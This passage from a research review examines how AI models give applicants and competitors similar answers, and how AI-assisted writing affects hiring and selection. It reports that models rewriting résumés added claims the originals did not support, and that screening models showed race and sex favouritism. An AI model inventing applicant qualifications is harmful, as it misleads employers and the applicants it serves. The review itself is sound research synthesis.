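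Applicants who hand the whole job to an AI agent may do worse. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues asked 16 language models and 301 people open questions such as "name any city". When there was nothing to gain by matching or differing, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time, and two people did so 14% of the time. When only different answers were rewarded, the rates fell to 27% for models and 4% for people. The models had understood the task, since their written reasoning was mostly about finding obscure answers. They were also able to vary their answers more, since two copies agreed only 12% of the time when each was told to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made almost no difference. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also found that copies do poorly in games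 that require them to choose different actions. It suggests this is because knowing that your partner reasons exactly as you do doesn't tell you which of you should move.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) measures this effect in a small experiment with the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win a point while the rest lose one. Each group of eleven mixed agents running a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with agents running a weaker one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If the strong agents spread themselves over the two sides as well as the game allows, they should keep an advantage however many of them there are. If they all follow the same reasoning, they make their own side the crowded one and lose.

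A lone strong agent earned 0.11 points a round more than its weaker rivals. With two or three strong agents the advantage was gone, and with six they earned 0.33 less than the weaker ones. Chong and colleagues had calculated a loss of 0.30 for agents that all follow the same reasoning and a gain of 0.36 for agents that spread out. The lone agent's advantage is within the noise, and the result for six comes from two runs, so the experiment is better evidence that a loss occurs than of its size. Giving every agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, partly because the agents seldom used it.

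### Leaving the crowded tool

Candidates can also differ by doing what Alice does and opening another chatbot. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, two different models trying to differ agreed 8% of the time, compared with 27% for two copies of one model. This is good evidence for Raghavan's hunch that switching tools does more than rewording the request, although two people matched half as often as two different models.

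Applicants can also give up AI altogether. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, worked out when they should. In their model AI improves each person's work by some amount but costs part of the value of being distinctive, and the cost rises with the number of others using the same model. If distinctiveness is worth nothing, AI is worth using whenever it improves the work at all. Otherwise the improvement has to exceed a share of distinctiveness's value equal to

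1 − e^(−XΔ)

where X is the number of other users and Δ is how much more alike the model's outputs are than those of unaided people.

Azad and Baten estimated Δ for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. Depending on the model and the task, the required share was between 12% and 28% with one other user, and between 73% and 96% with ten. The highest estimate was for slogans by GPT-5.4. At that estimate, if AI help were worth half as much as being distinctive, GPT-5.4 would be worth using for a slogan only if no more than two rivals also used it.

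These thresholds are probably too high for real contests. The formula treats Δ, an average difference in similarity scores, as the chance that two entries clash, but two slogans can be fairly similar without clashing. The estimates also come from raw model output, while many applicants edit what they get. The prediction that depends less on these choices is that AI use should eventually stop growing in contests that prize originality and become nearly universal in contests that don't.

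Raghavan expects competition among users to change the tools in the long run. He proved that unless a tool ranks every output perfectly, some other tool can take part of its market once there are enough players, so a developer can do well by filling a gap that the leading tools leave. But developers also compete on public leaderboards, where everyone faces the same tests. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models this competition and shows that if all developers turn investment into capabilities in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same profile of capabilities. Under certain conditions, developers with similar production methods also end up nearly alike. If leaderboards matter more to developers than users' need to stand out, an applicant who leaves a chatbot that many rivals use may find that the next one tends to give much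 the same answers.

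## Measurements of how alike AI-assisted texts and ideas are

Researchers can test whether rival chatbots give much the same answers. They have measured how alike texts are when models write alone and when people write with AI help. The results depend heavily on the method, because two sensible measures can rank the same texts in opposite orders.

### Shared phrases, embeddings and distinct ideas

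Suppose three firms answer the council's question about sick cover:

- Firm A: "We keep a list of trained relief cleaners who live near each school."
- Firm B: "If someone is ill, a stand-in from our local reserve takes the shift."
- Firm C: "We keep a list of staffing agencies that work near each school."

One phrase measure, Rouge-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. It doubles the length of that sequence and divides by the total number of words in the two texts. A and C share eight words and have 25 between them, which gives 0.64. A and B share only the word "a", which gives 0.08. Software that looks for copied wording would therefore pair A with C, even though A and B offer the council the same idea, a reserve of local cleaners, and C would ring an agency.

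Most recent studies use embeddings instead. An embedding model converts a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Researchers treat each list as a direction in space and compare two texts by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They measure the similarity of a whole pool by averaging the cosine over all pairs.

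Two texts can have a high cosine for reasons unrelated to their ideas, such as a shared topic. In a simplified embedding with only two numbers, the first might reflect the topic and the second the idea, though real embeddings don't separate the two so neatly. Two slogans about clean schools might get (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their ideas are opposite, but their cosine is (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8 because they share a topic.

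The scale of cosine similarity also differs between embedding models. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.11 with one model and 0.92 with another. They also cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10 words and then to their first 150. With the second model, the average similarity was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150, although the comments' authors and topics were the same. If chatbots lead applicants to write longer letters, some measures will show the letters becoming more alike even if their content is as varied as before.

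Counting ideas avoids these problems, but a person or a language model must decide which texts express the same idea. Researchers often report an "effective number" of ideas, which gives little weight to rare ones. It equals e raised to the power −Σ p ln p, where p is each idea's share of the pool. If eight of ten slogans express one idea and the other two each express an idea of their own, the pool contains three ideas but its effective number is 1.9. It is about as varied as a pool split evenly between two ideas.

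These disagreements arise in real data too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared an early and a finished version of the same model on story prompts. A measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average embedding distance between stories (1 minus the cosine) fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model used many different phrases to tell similar stories. The opposite can happen when people use AI to rewrite a text. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts found that language models kept the core content but made the writing more uniform. More uniform writing would matter to a poetry prize but would matter little to the council, which wants to know what each firm will do.

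### Why one model gives many people the same answer

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word and then drawing one. It first learns these probabilities in pretraining, from an enormous amount of text, so familiar answers start out more likely. For example, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model asked for a metaphor about time is likely to do the same.

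Developers then train the model on examples of good answers to instructions, a stage called instruction tuning. Many add preference training, in which people, or models used in their place, compare answers and the developer makes the preferred kind more likely. Suppose that before preference training, a model asked for a metaphor for time chooses a river in 50% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 20%. Two people who ask for a metaphor will get the same one 38% of the time. If judges tend to like the river best, and training makes it seven times as likely relative to the others, the shares become 87.5%, 7.5% and 5%. Two people will now get the same metaphor 77% of the time. The judges compare answers to one request at a time, so they have no reason to mark the river down because other people get it too.

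Applicants for one job or contract who use the same AI model ask it for nearly the same thing, and Raghavan's tests suggested that differences in how they phrase the request change the output little. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also found that answers to paraphrases of a question contained identical phrases.

Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from preference training. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes the training data and the intermediate versions. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 kinds of task, and the researchers measured the average embedding distance between the answers. The average distance was 0.32 for the pretrained model and 0.11 or 0.12 for the two main finished versions.

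One of these versions was instruction-tuned on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. It lost 62% of its variety at that stage and only 4% more in preference training. The other version's examples came from more varied sources, and it lost 38% in instruction tuning and 23% in preference training. Models that skipped both stages and were instead trained with rewards for checkable results kept 93% of their variety on average. Either stage can therefore reduce variety, depending on the data.

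Some of the narrowing was an improvement, because it came from the model making fewer mistakes. Only 38% of the narrowing on a set of short programming problems occurred among correct answers, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. In story writing, a language model acting as judge chose the finished models' stories over the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. A buyer who wanted one story would probably welcome the change, but one choosing among ten might not.

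Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the favourite answers are already present after pretraining and that later stages only bring them out. They gave the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model a small amount of instruction tuning that included 30 metaphors, none about the topics they would test. When they asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics, it had a clear favourite for four.

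The researchers next tried to give the model new favourite metaphors by adding one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When they added the model's existing favourite, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When they added an odd one, comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and compared time to a river in 48% of the answers. The model adopted the odd metaphor only after they added five to seven copies of it.

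These results are compatible with those of Karouzos and colleagues if pretraining determines which answer a model favours and later training determines how strongly it favours that answer. If so, models from different companies should often favour the same answers, because companies pretrain on much of the same public text. Instruction tuning can also pass answers from one company's model to another's. Olmo 3's instruction-tuning examples came from the Chinese models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 and from several of OpenAI's GPT models.

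### Tests of models on their own

In the best-known test, Jiang and colleagues chose 100 of 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each of 25 models answer every one 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues offer only as a guide to the scale. A sampling method designed to increase variety helped a little, but 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

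Responses from different companies' models also resembled each other, with average cosine similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When Jiang and colleagues plotted the 25 models' metaphors for time, the metaphors formed two visible groups, a large one about rivers and a small one about weavers. They called the whole pattern an "artificial hivemind".

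Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to score as far more similar than answers to unrelated requests. Using responses shared by Jiang and colleagues, they examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. That share is only a third to a half of the one Jiang and colleagues found among all same-request pairs. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

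Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model read each metaphor for time and note what it compared time to. Among 2,150 responses from 43 of Jiang and colleagues' models, 90% mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving. Most of the others made a variety of rarer comparisons. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, which makes it an unusually favourable example for showing similarity.

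Newer models still give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 81% of the models' metaphors for time mentioned a river. The average similarity across all twelve topics was 0.805, about what Jiang and colleagues had found.

Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers, because neither has human answers to the same requests. People asked for a metaphor about time might choose a river nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of human answers online, but they did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

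Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison of models with people used seven models, each from a different company. In the alternative uses test, participants think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork. In forward flow, they repeatedly give the next word that comes to mind, for up to 20 words. In the divergent association task, they list ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

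Models and people scored about equally on the originality of individual answers, but the models' answers were much more alike. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers from two different models or two different people, so a higher number means more variety.

| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
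| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Some of the gap in the first row seems to come from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap between models and people shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. Some participants may have used chatbots, so Wenger and Kenett also checked their results against data from before ChatGPT, in which people's answers were about as varied. However, the models are now old, and seven is a small sample of the market.

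### Does a rival company's model help?

Wenger and Kenett's data suggest that switching to another company's model does little to make an applicant's ideas more distinctive. In a separate run of the alternative uses test with ten objects, the average distance was 0.445 between models from different companies and 0.441 between five models from Meta's Llama family. But the Llama models differed in size and version, so the test doesn't show how two copies of one model compare with two different models, which is what an applicant whose rivals use exactly the same model needs to know.

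In Jiang and colleagues' data, one model's answers to a request usually had an average similarity above 0.8, while answers from pairs of different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues put the similarity of two different ideas offered in reply to the same request at 0.70 to 0.72, so answers from the least similar pairs of models are hardly more alike than that. The effect of switching models may therefore depend on which one a firm chooses. DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model from Alibaba scored 0.82, so a firm that switched from one to the other would get answers that were almost no more distinctive.

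Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if each model had its own style, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were interchangeable. On this measure, the models overlap a good deal but remain distinguishable.

Switching models made a bigger difference in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, but their task had thousands of valid short answers, such as the name of any city. On business problems, different models may still favour the same kind of solution. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that the solutions proposed by models from different companies leaned heavily towards digital technology. A buyer who receives ten app proposals from ten chatbots may find that they differ in detail but still want a different kind of solution.

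Switching to a different AI model seems to reduce the chance of matching a rival's exact words or first idea, but the new model's answers are still likely to resemble the rival's more than another person's would.

### People who write with AI help

Applicants rarely submit a chatbot's answer unedited, so experiments with human writers better reflect what evaluators receive. The early experiments used models that are now several generations old.

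Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers to write 300 essays of around 300 words each on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, which had no instruction or preference training, and one with InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five suggested continuations. They accepted about 70% of the suggestions they asked for, and the models contributed roughly a third of the text.

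To compare the essays' content, Padmakumar and He summarised each one as a list of key points and measured how similar the lists were with Rouge-L. The average similarity was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT average was reliably higher than that for essays written alone, by about 8%. The writers used both models about equally, which suggests that the increase came from InstructGPT's tuning rather than from AI help in general.

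The share of five-word phrases that repeated another in the pool rose more sharply, from 0.9% without help to 2.3% with InstructGPT. The sentences that writers typed themselves were as varied as those written without help. The added similarity came from InstructGPT's text, so it would probably be larger if applicants let the model write everything.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) studied ideas rather than phrasing in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote without help, some could get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Compared with stories written without help, novelty ratings were 5.4% higher when writers could get one idea and 8.1% higher when they could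 get up to five.

Doshi and Hauser also found that stories became more alike when writers saw AI ideas. They measured each story's cosine similarity to the average of the others in its group, multiplied by 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points when writers saw one idea and by 0.72 when they saw five, so the extra ideas did little to restore variety. The increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores for stories written without help, which was only 8.1 points.

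Liu and Shu re-examined these stories with three other embedding models and found an effect of 0.29 to 0.50 standard deviations with all of them, compared with 0.56 in the original data. The stories written with AI ideas were 10% to 17% longer, and adjusting for length reduced the effect to 0.21 in the one model for which they report it. A standard correction, which removes what all the stories have in common and then rescales what remains, reversed the result and made the AI-assisted stories look more varied. Liu and Shu attribute the reversal to the rescaling, which exaggerates small differences between typical texts, and think the original finding is real.

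In the same experiment, Doshi and Hauser had measured each writer's creativity beforehand with the divergent association task. Five AI ideas raised the novelty ratings of the least creative writers by 10.7% and those of the most creative writers hardly at all, which left the two groups about level. In Cowgill and colleagues' terms, this compression is a negative covariance between expertise and the boost from AI.

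AI suggestions can also make texts more alike by moving one group's style towards another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people in India and the United States complete writing tasks about their own culture, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. In an international competition, such suggestions could remove what distinguishes some applicants while barely changing others.

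Brainstorming experiments have produced mixed results. Several found the same pattern as Doshi and Hauser, including one by Anderson and colleagues in which chatbot users felt more productive but their ideas became more alike as a group. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), the ideas of people helped by a language model became less varied from one round to the next, while people without help kept their variety or slightly increased it. People who had received general strategies went on producing more similar ideas than the unaided group, but those who had received ready-made ideas did not reliably differ from that group.

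*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) found the opposite effect. Participants saw ideas from earlier participants, in some cases mixed with ideas from ChatGPT, and then added their own. Those who saw many AI ideas produced more varied ideas. In the groups that saw only human examples, people gradually copied one another and variety fell. The AI ideas seem to have interrupted this pattern. But most applicants probably do something closer to asking a chatbot to draft their entry, which is quite different from reading AI examples mixed with human ones.

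Changes in text length can also make writing on public websites look as if it is converging. An analysis of Reddit comments had concluded that conservative users became more alike after the release of ChatGPT. Liu and Shu replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, and this reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservative and liberal users. They also examined 575,000 answers on eight Stack Exchange sites. On two technical sites, measured similarity jumped after ChatGPT's release, but the answers had also become longer. Random answers of matching length produced the same jump, and Liu and Shu found no convergence on the technical sites after allowing for length. These results are weak evidence that AI-assisted writing stays varied, because nobody knows how many of the comments and answers involved AI. They do give a stronger reason to distrust before-and-after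 comparisons of application letters that ignore length.

### Can better prompts restore variety?

Wenger and Kenett asked their seven models to be creative. In the strongest prompt, they told each model that it was about to take a creativity test and promised it $200 for the top score. The average distance between the models' answers rose from 0.459 to 0.576, about two fifths of the way to the average for people's answers. Even telling the models to be bland and unoriginal raised the distance slightly, to 0.492.

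Schaeffer and colleagues ran a larger test on newer models. They wrote five alternatives to a plain request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most models would say and then do something else. They sent each version to 15 models on twelve topics and collected 50 answers each time. The poet prompt increased variety the most, raising the effective rank of the pooled answers (roughly the number of independent directions in which their embeddings spread) from 44 to 120. Every model received the same instruction, so applicants who all type "be original" might still gain some variety.

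The number of ideas rose much less. When a language model sorted the answers by idea, the most common idea's share of the answers it could classify fell from 48% to about 34% under the strongest prompts. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The sorting model also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, so the counts are less certain. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were good.

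*Prompting Diverse Ideas*, an earlier experiment with GPT-4, compared 35 pools of product ideas made with different prompting strategies. Schaeffer and colleagues list it among the studies in which prompts raised measured variety. *IDEAFix* found that prompting strategies could make single ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still clustered together. Karouzos and colleagues found no gain from switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning, and concluded that changes made when using a model cannot undo the narrowing. They did not test rewording the request, so their conclusion is too broad if it includes that. An applicant can make an entry read differently from the default by adding one sentence to the prompt, but it is harder to get a different idea that way.

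### No competition and no winner

Participants in the writing experiments had little reason to avoid sounding alike. Doshi and Hauser paid no bonus for a good or unusual story, and Padmakumar and He required writers to request at least five suggestions per essay. In the previous section's experiment, writers who had an incentive to be different produced more varied stories. The tests of models alone resemble a competition even less, because every model received the same short request, without the private detail a real bidder could add.

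The studies also lacked evaluators who had to choose between entries. The c in the selection-gain formula is the correlation between the qualities of two entries, and the cosine similarity of their texts cannot replace it. One word can make the difference between a memorable slogan and a dull one, and two slogans with nothing in common can be equally forgettable.

Doshi and Hauser's study comes closest to testing competitive selection, but its raters scored stories one at a time and did not pick the best. With AI assistance, average ratings rose and the stories became more alike, so the best story in an AI-assisted pool could be better or worse than the best in an unaided one. The result depends on how widely quality varies within each pool and whether evaluators can spot the best entry. Researchers can measure both by having evaluators pick winners.

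## Experiments in which someone has to pick a winner

Cowgill and colleagues tested their model in two experiments in spring and summer 2023, one on hiring and one on start-up investing. They recruited writers and evaluators through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Each of the 343 writers had worked in only one of two fields: data science or management consulting in the hiring experiment, and retail or education in the start-up experiment. Each person wrote one pitch in the field they knew and one in the field they didn't, and then got access to ChatGPT to rewrite both. The researchers therefore knew which half of the pitches came from people without relevant experience.

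The 801 evaluators had hiring or investing experience in the field they judged. Each read eight pitches, and the researchers told them which ones were written with ChatGPT's help. Evaluators rated each pitch from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that its writer was an expert by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. They also said how much they would pay, up to $100, for better evidence, such as a background check on the applicant or market research on the business idea.

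### How much accuracy evaluators lost

Cowgill and colleagues report that evaluators gave pitches written with ChatGPT slightly higher marks for quality, but put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% whether or not the writers used ChatGPT. The evaluators' screening errors rose by 4% to 9% when writers used it.

The 4% and 9% figures come from different measures. The 4% is a rise in uncertainty, meaning that evaluators' estimates of the chance that a writer was an expert moved closer to 50%. The 9% is a rise in the squared gap between the evaluator's estimate and the truth, measured on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, the average squared error rose by only 0.003, from about 0.30, which could easily be chance.

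The logarithm gives the most weight to judgements that were nearly perfect. An evaluator who gives an expert 90% has a squared error of 0.01, and one who gives 70% has an error of 0.09. The difference is only 0.08, but on a logarithmic scale it counts as a ninefold increase. When writers had ChatGPT, the share of judgements in the most accurate category fell from 22% to 19%, and the share in the least accurate category fell from 17% to 16%. ChatGPT mainly made evaluators less sure of themselves, so they gave fewer confident correct answers and made slightly fewer confident mistakes.

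The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. Their average squared error was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have had by answering 50% every time. Of the pitches they thought more than 80% likely to come from an expert, 54% did, compared with 44% of those they thought at most 20% likely. Cowgill and colleagues point out that decades of research have found employers and investors to be poor judges of talent. These short pitches were a weak signal even without AI, so the experiments can't show how much accuracy evaluators would lose if AI weakened a strong one.

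The results do show compression. The variance of evaluators' ratings fell by about 9%, and the variance of a readability score fell by more than half. Experts' pitches outscored non-experts' by 0.18 points on the five-point scale without ChatGPT and by 0.13 points with it, although the change in that gap is within the margin of error.

Evaluators seem to have noticed the loss, as they were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for outside evidence, an extra $2.10 to $2.40 on a base of about $37. In a follow-up survey, recruiters most often wanted interviews and investors most often wanted market research. Nataliya Wright, one of the researchers, warns in a Columbia Business School article that evaluators without reliable signals may lean more on their biases about gender, race or which university someone attended.

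### Writers from non-English-speaking countries

Cowgill and colleagues estimated the covariance between expertise and the boost from AI at −0.012, meaning a slightly larger boost for non-experts. The evidence for an overall difference is weak (p = 0.072).

However, the average combines opposite results for two groups. The covariance was −0.034 for writers from English-speaking countries and +0.056 for writers from other countries, such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea. Both estimates are far from what chance would produce. Evaluators' accuracy also changed as the model predicts. On the logarithmic measure, ChatGPT raised errors by about 17% for writers from English-speaking countries and lowered them by about as much for the others.

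The researchers had expected something like this. A Polish entrepreneur who has spent a career in education may struggle with English but know the English names of the software that schools use, which is enough to steer ChatGPT and notice its mistakes. Someone with the same English and no background in education can do neither. In line with this, experts from non-English-speaking countries changed their pitches more than non-experts from those countries did after getting ChatGPT.

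Other results fit less well. Evaluators' uncertainty did not fall reliably for this group. ChatGPT also raised these writers' ratings less than those of writers from English-speaking countries, even though in the model a higher covariance leads to better pitches, because evaluators trust the pitches more and writers then work harder. The finding that AI can help evaluators is promising, but it rests mainly on one measure of error.

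Two features of the design probably make the overall loss look smaller than it would be in a real competition. Evaluators knew which pitches had AI help, whereas employers usually have to guess, and in the model that uncertainty makes them less accurate. Some writers may also have used ChatGPT for their first drafts, although the researchers dropped those who admitted it. Separately, the ChatGPT version was always a second attempt, and second drafts tend to be better anyway, though this affects quality more than accuracy.

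Evaluators judged the pitches one by one and did not have to choose a winner, but Cowgill and colleagues also turned the judgements into rankings. Pitches by experts ranked four to five percentiles higher in perceived expertise, and access to ChatGPT had no effect on this ranking.

### Recruiters reading cover letters

*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026) used real recruiters and jobs that the applicants might want. The researchers invited 137 job-seeking students who were about to graduate from Tilburg and Utrecht universities to spend an hour writing a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The best three letters won up to €500, and recruiters could ask to meet strong applicants.

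The researchers chose at random which students could use ChatGPT 3.5 and gave them a ten-minute lesson in writing prompts. They blocked chatbots for the others, 18% of whom tried to open ChatGPT anyway. Two recruiters from the chosen company then graded each application without knowing that some students had used AI.

Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Weaker applicants gained most, so the gap in grades again narrowed. Recruiters were still no more likely to choose students with ChatGPT for an interview, although with only 137 students the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

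ChatGPT improved the letters' introductions and conclusions, which recruiters cared little about. They cared most about why the applicant wanted the job and how clear the letter was. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT to help explain their motivation, but that section did not get noticeably better. Clarity didn't improve either, because the letters had 39% fewer grammatical mistakes but longer words. These recruiters were roughly like a council that ignores how well a cleaning bid reads and looks for the number of trained cleaners. Newer models write much better than ChatGPT 3.5, so they may be more convincing about motivation, whether or not the applicant is motivated.

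In a second experiment, 401 other recruiters graded some of the same letters. The researchers told some recruiters which letters involved AI, and told the rest only that some did. On average, knowing made no difference to the grades. But when recruiters knew that a very good letter was written without AI, they rated it higher and were more likely to invite its writer to the next stage. This did not happen with weak or middling letters.

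This fits Spence's theory, since writing a very good letter without AI still takes skill and effort. But an applicant gets the premium only if recruiters believe the letter was written without AI, and recruiters who tried to guess which letters involved AI did no better than chance. To them, an applicant who spent an evening writing an excellent letter without help therefore looks the same as one who spent five minutes with a chatbot.

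Abbas Nejad and colleagues fed their results into a model of a job market in which employers know that letters are inflated and discount all of them. They estimated that poorer matching of people to jobs would reduce the economy's efficiency by up to 0.8%, compared with a world in which jobseekers don't use language models. That figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, so the experiments are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

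### Software that ranks résumés

Recruiters could look past polished introductions, but employers increasingly use software to rank applicants before a person reads anything. One common method scores each résumé by how similar its text is to the job advert. In *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, Pappalardo (2026) simulated what happens to such a ranking when every applicant uses a model to rewrite their résumé for the advert.

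The simulation used real résumés and adverts from before ChatGPT, so the starting texts were people's own work. The résumés covered eight occupations, and three open-weight models rewrote them ten times in succession, using four kinds of prompt. The résumés came to match the adverts better and became more like each other. In a pool of 20 applicants, more than half of the top five were different applicants after a single rewrite.

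Ranking the 20 applicants at random would replace three quarters of the original top five on average, so one rewrite changed the shortlist at least two thirds as much as chance would.

Pappalardo checked the rewritten sentences against the original résumés and found that between 37% and 74% of the sentences contained something the original did not support. Replacing or removing this material undid nearly all of the gain in match, and the résumés were no longer more alike than before the rewriting. Even so, more than a third of the original top five were still missing from the shortlist.

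Rewording can change the ranking of candidates with similar scores, even when nobody invents anything. Suppose one résumé scores 0.62 for similarity to the job advert and another scores 0.60. Rewording might add only 0.01 to the first, because it already uses the advert's vocabulary, but 0.04 to the second, which describes the same kind of experience in other words. The second applicant now ranks higher, and an employer who checks every fact in both résumés will find nothing wrong.

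The simulation doesn't show that employers would hire worse people, because similarity to a job advert doesn't measure ability. The original ranking may have placed some applicants higher because they happened to use the right words, in which case losing it would matter little. Testing this requires applicants whose true order of ability is known.

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented six candidates for each of 17 occupations, two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They wrote up each candidate's profile in five ways: as a plain list of bullet points, with added padding, as paragraphs, polished as an AI tool would do it, and jumbled, as if software had extracted the text from a badly laid-out file. An automatic check rejected versions that dropped a required fact or added a relevant skill.

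Chen and Xiao had six small open models score each résumé separately, then compared the scores in pairs. The best model, a version of Llama 3.1, gave the stronger applicant the higher score 78% of the time. But when the researchers changed only the résumés' presentation, the result of a comparison changed 30% of the time for that model and between 29% and 46% of the time for the others. For one weaker model, AI polish changed 40% of results, messy layout 47% and padding 25%.

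Some of these changes were not mistakes. A fifth of the pairs were applicants from the same tier, where either order is defensible, and some changes corrected an earlier error. Consistent verdicts can also be inaccurate. Two simple programs that match words between the résumé and the job description changed their verdicts only 4% to 5% of the time, partly because the rewritten résumés kept many of the key phrases. But they picked the stronger applicant slightly less than half the time, which is no better than chance.

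Bigger models do better at spotting the stronger applicant. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications plus some extra ones. Castleman and colleagues wrote the résumés with two different models, since an AI judge may favour text from its own model. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, picked the better applicant in 96% of pairs, but many other models scored below 95%. When two résumés listed the same qualifications in different words, and had names or awards suggesting applicants of different races or sexes, models often picked a favourite even though they could have declined to choose.

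### An error checker for half a million jobseekers

Writing help looks much better in the largest experiment on it, which predates ChatGPT. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who signed up to an online labour platform in June and July 2021. The platform offered a random half of them software that underlined mistakes in their profile, which serves as a résumé, and suggested corrections. The software couldn't write the profile for them.

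Profiles in the group with the software had only about 5% fewer errors per word. Yet 3.34% of that group found work within a month, compared with 3.09% of the others, an increase of 8%. In the paper's first version, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) put the likely range for that increase at 3% to 13%. Among people who found work, those with the software earned 10% more per hour, which the researchers attribute to a change in who got hired. Jobseekers with the software did not apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so the difference seems to come from how employers read their profiles.

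Wiles and colleagues use the experiment to compare two views of good writing. On the "signaling view", good writing is evidence of ability, so software that helps everyone write well should lead employers to hire worse people and be disappointed. On the "clarity view", good writing helps employers see the facts about an applicant, so the software should lead to better decisions. Employers did not seem disappointed. They gave workers from the two groups almost identical private ratings, 8.84 and 8.835 out of 10, and rehired them about equally often.

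That is reasonable evidence for the clarity view, but the ratings could have missed a drop in the quality of workers hired. Only about one in thirteen hires in the software group was extra, and the rest would probably have found work anyway. If employers had rated the extra workers a full point lower, the group's average would have dropped by about 0.07, which is within the 0.1 margin of error. Van Inwegen and colleagues are more confident in the ratings, and calculated that they would probably have detected extra hires who were 0.2 standard deviations worse.

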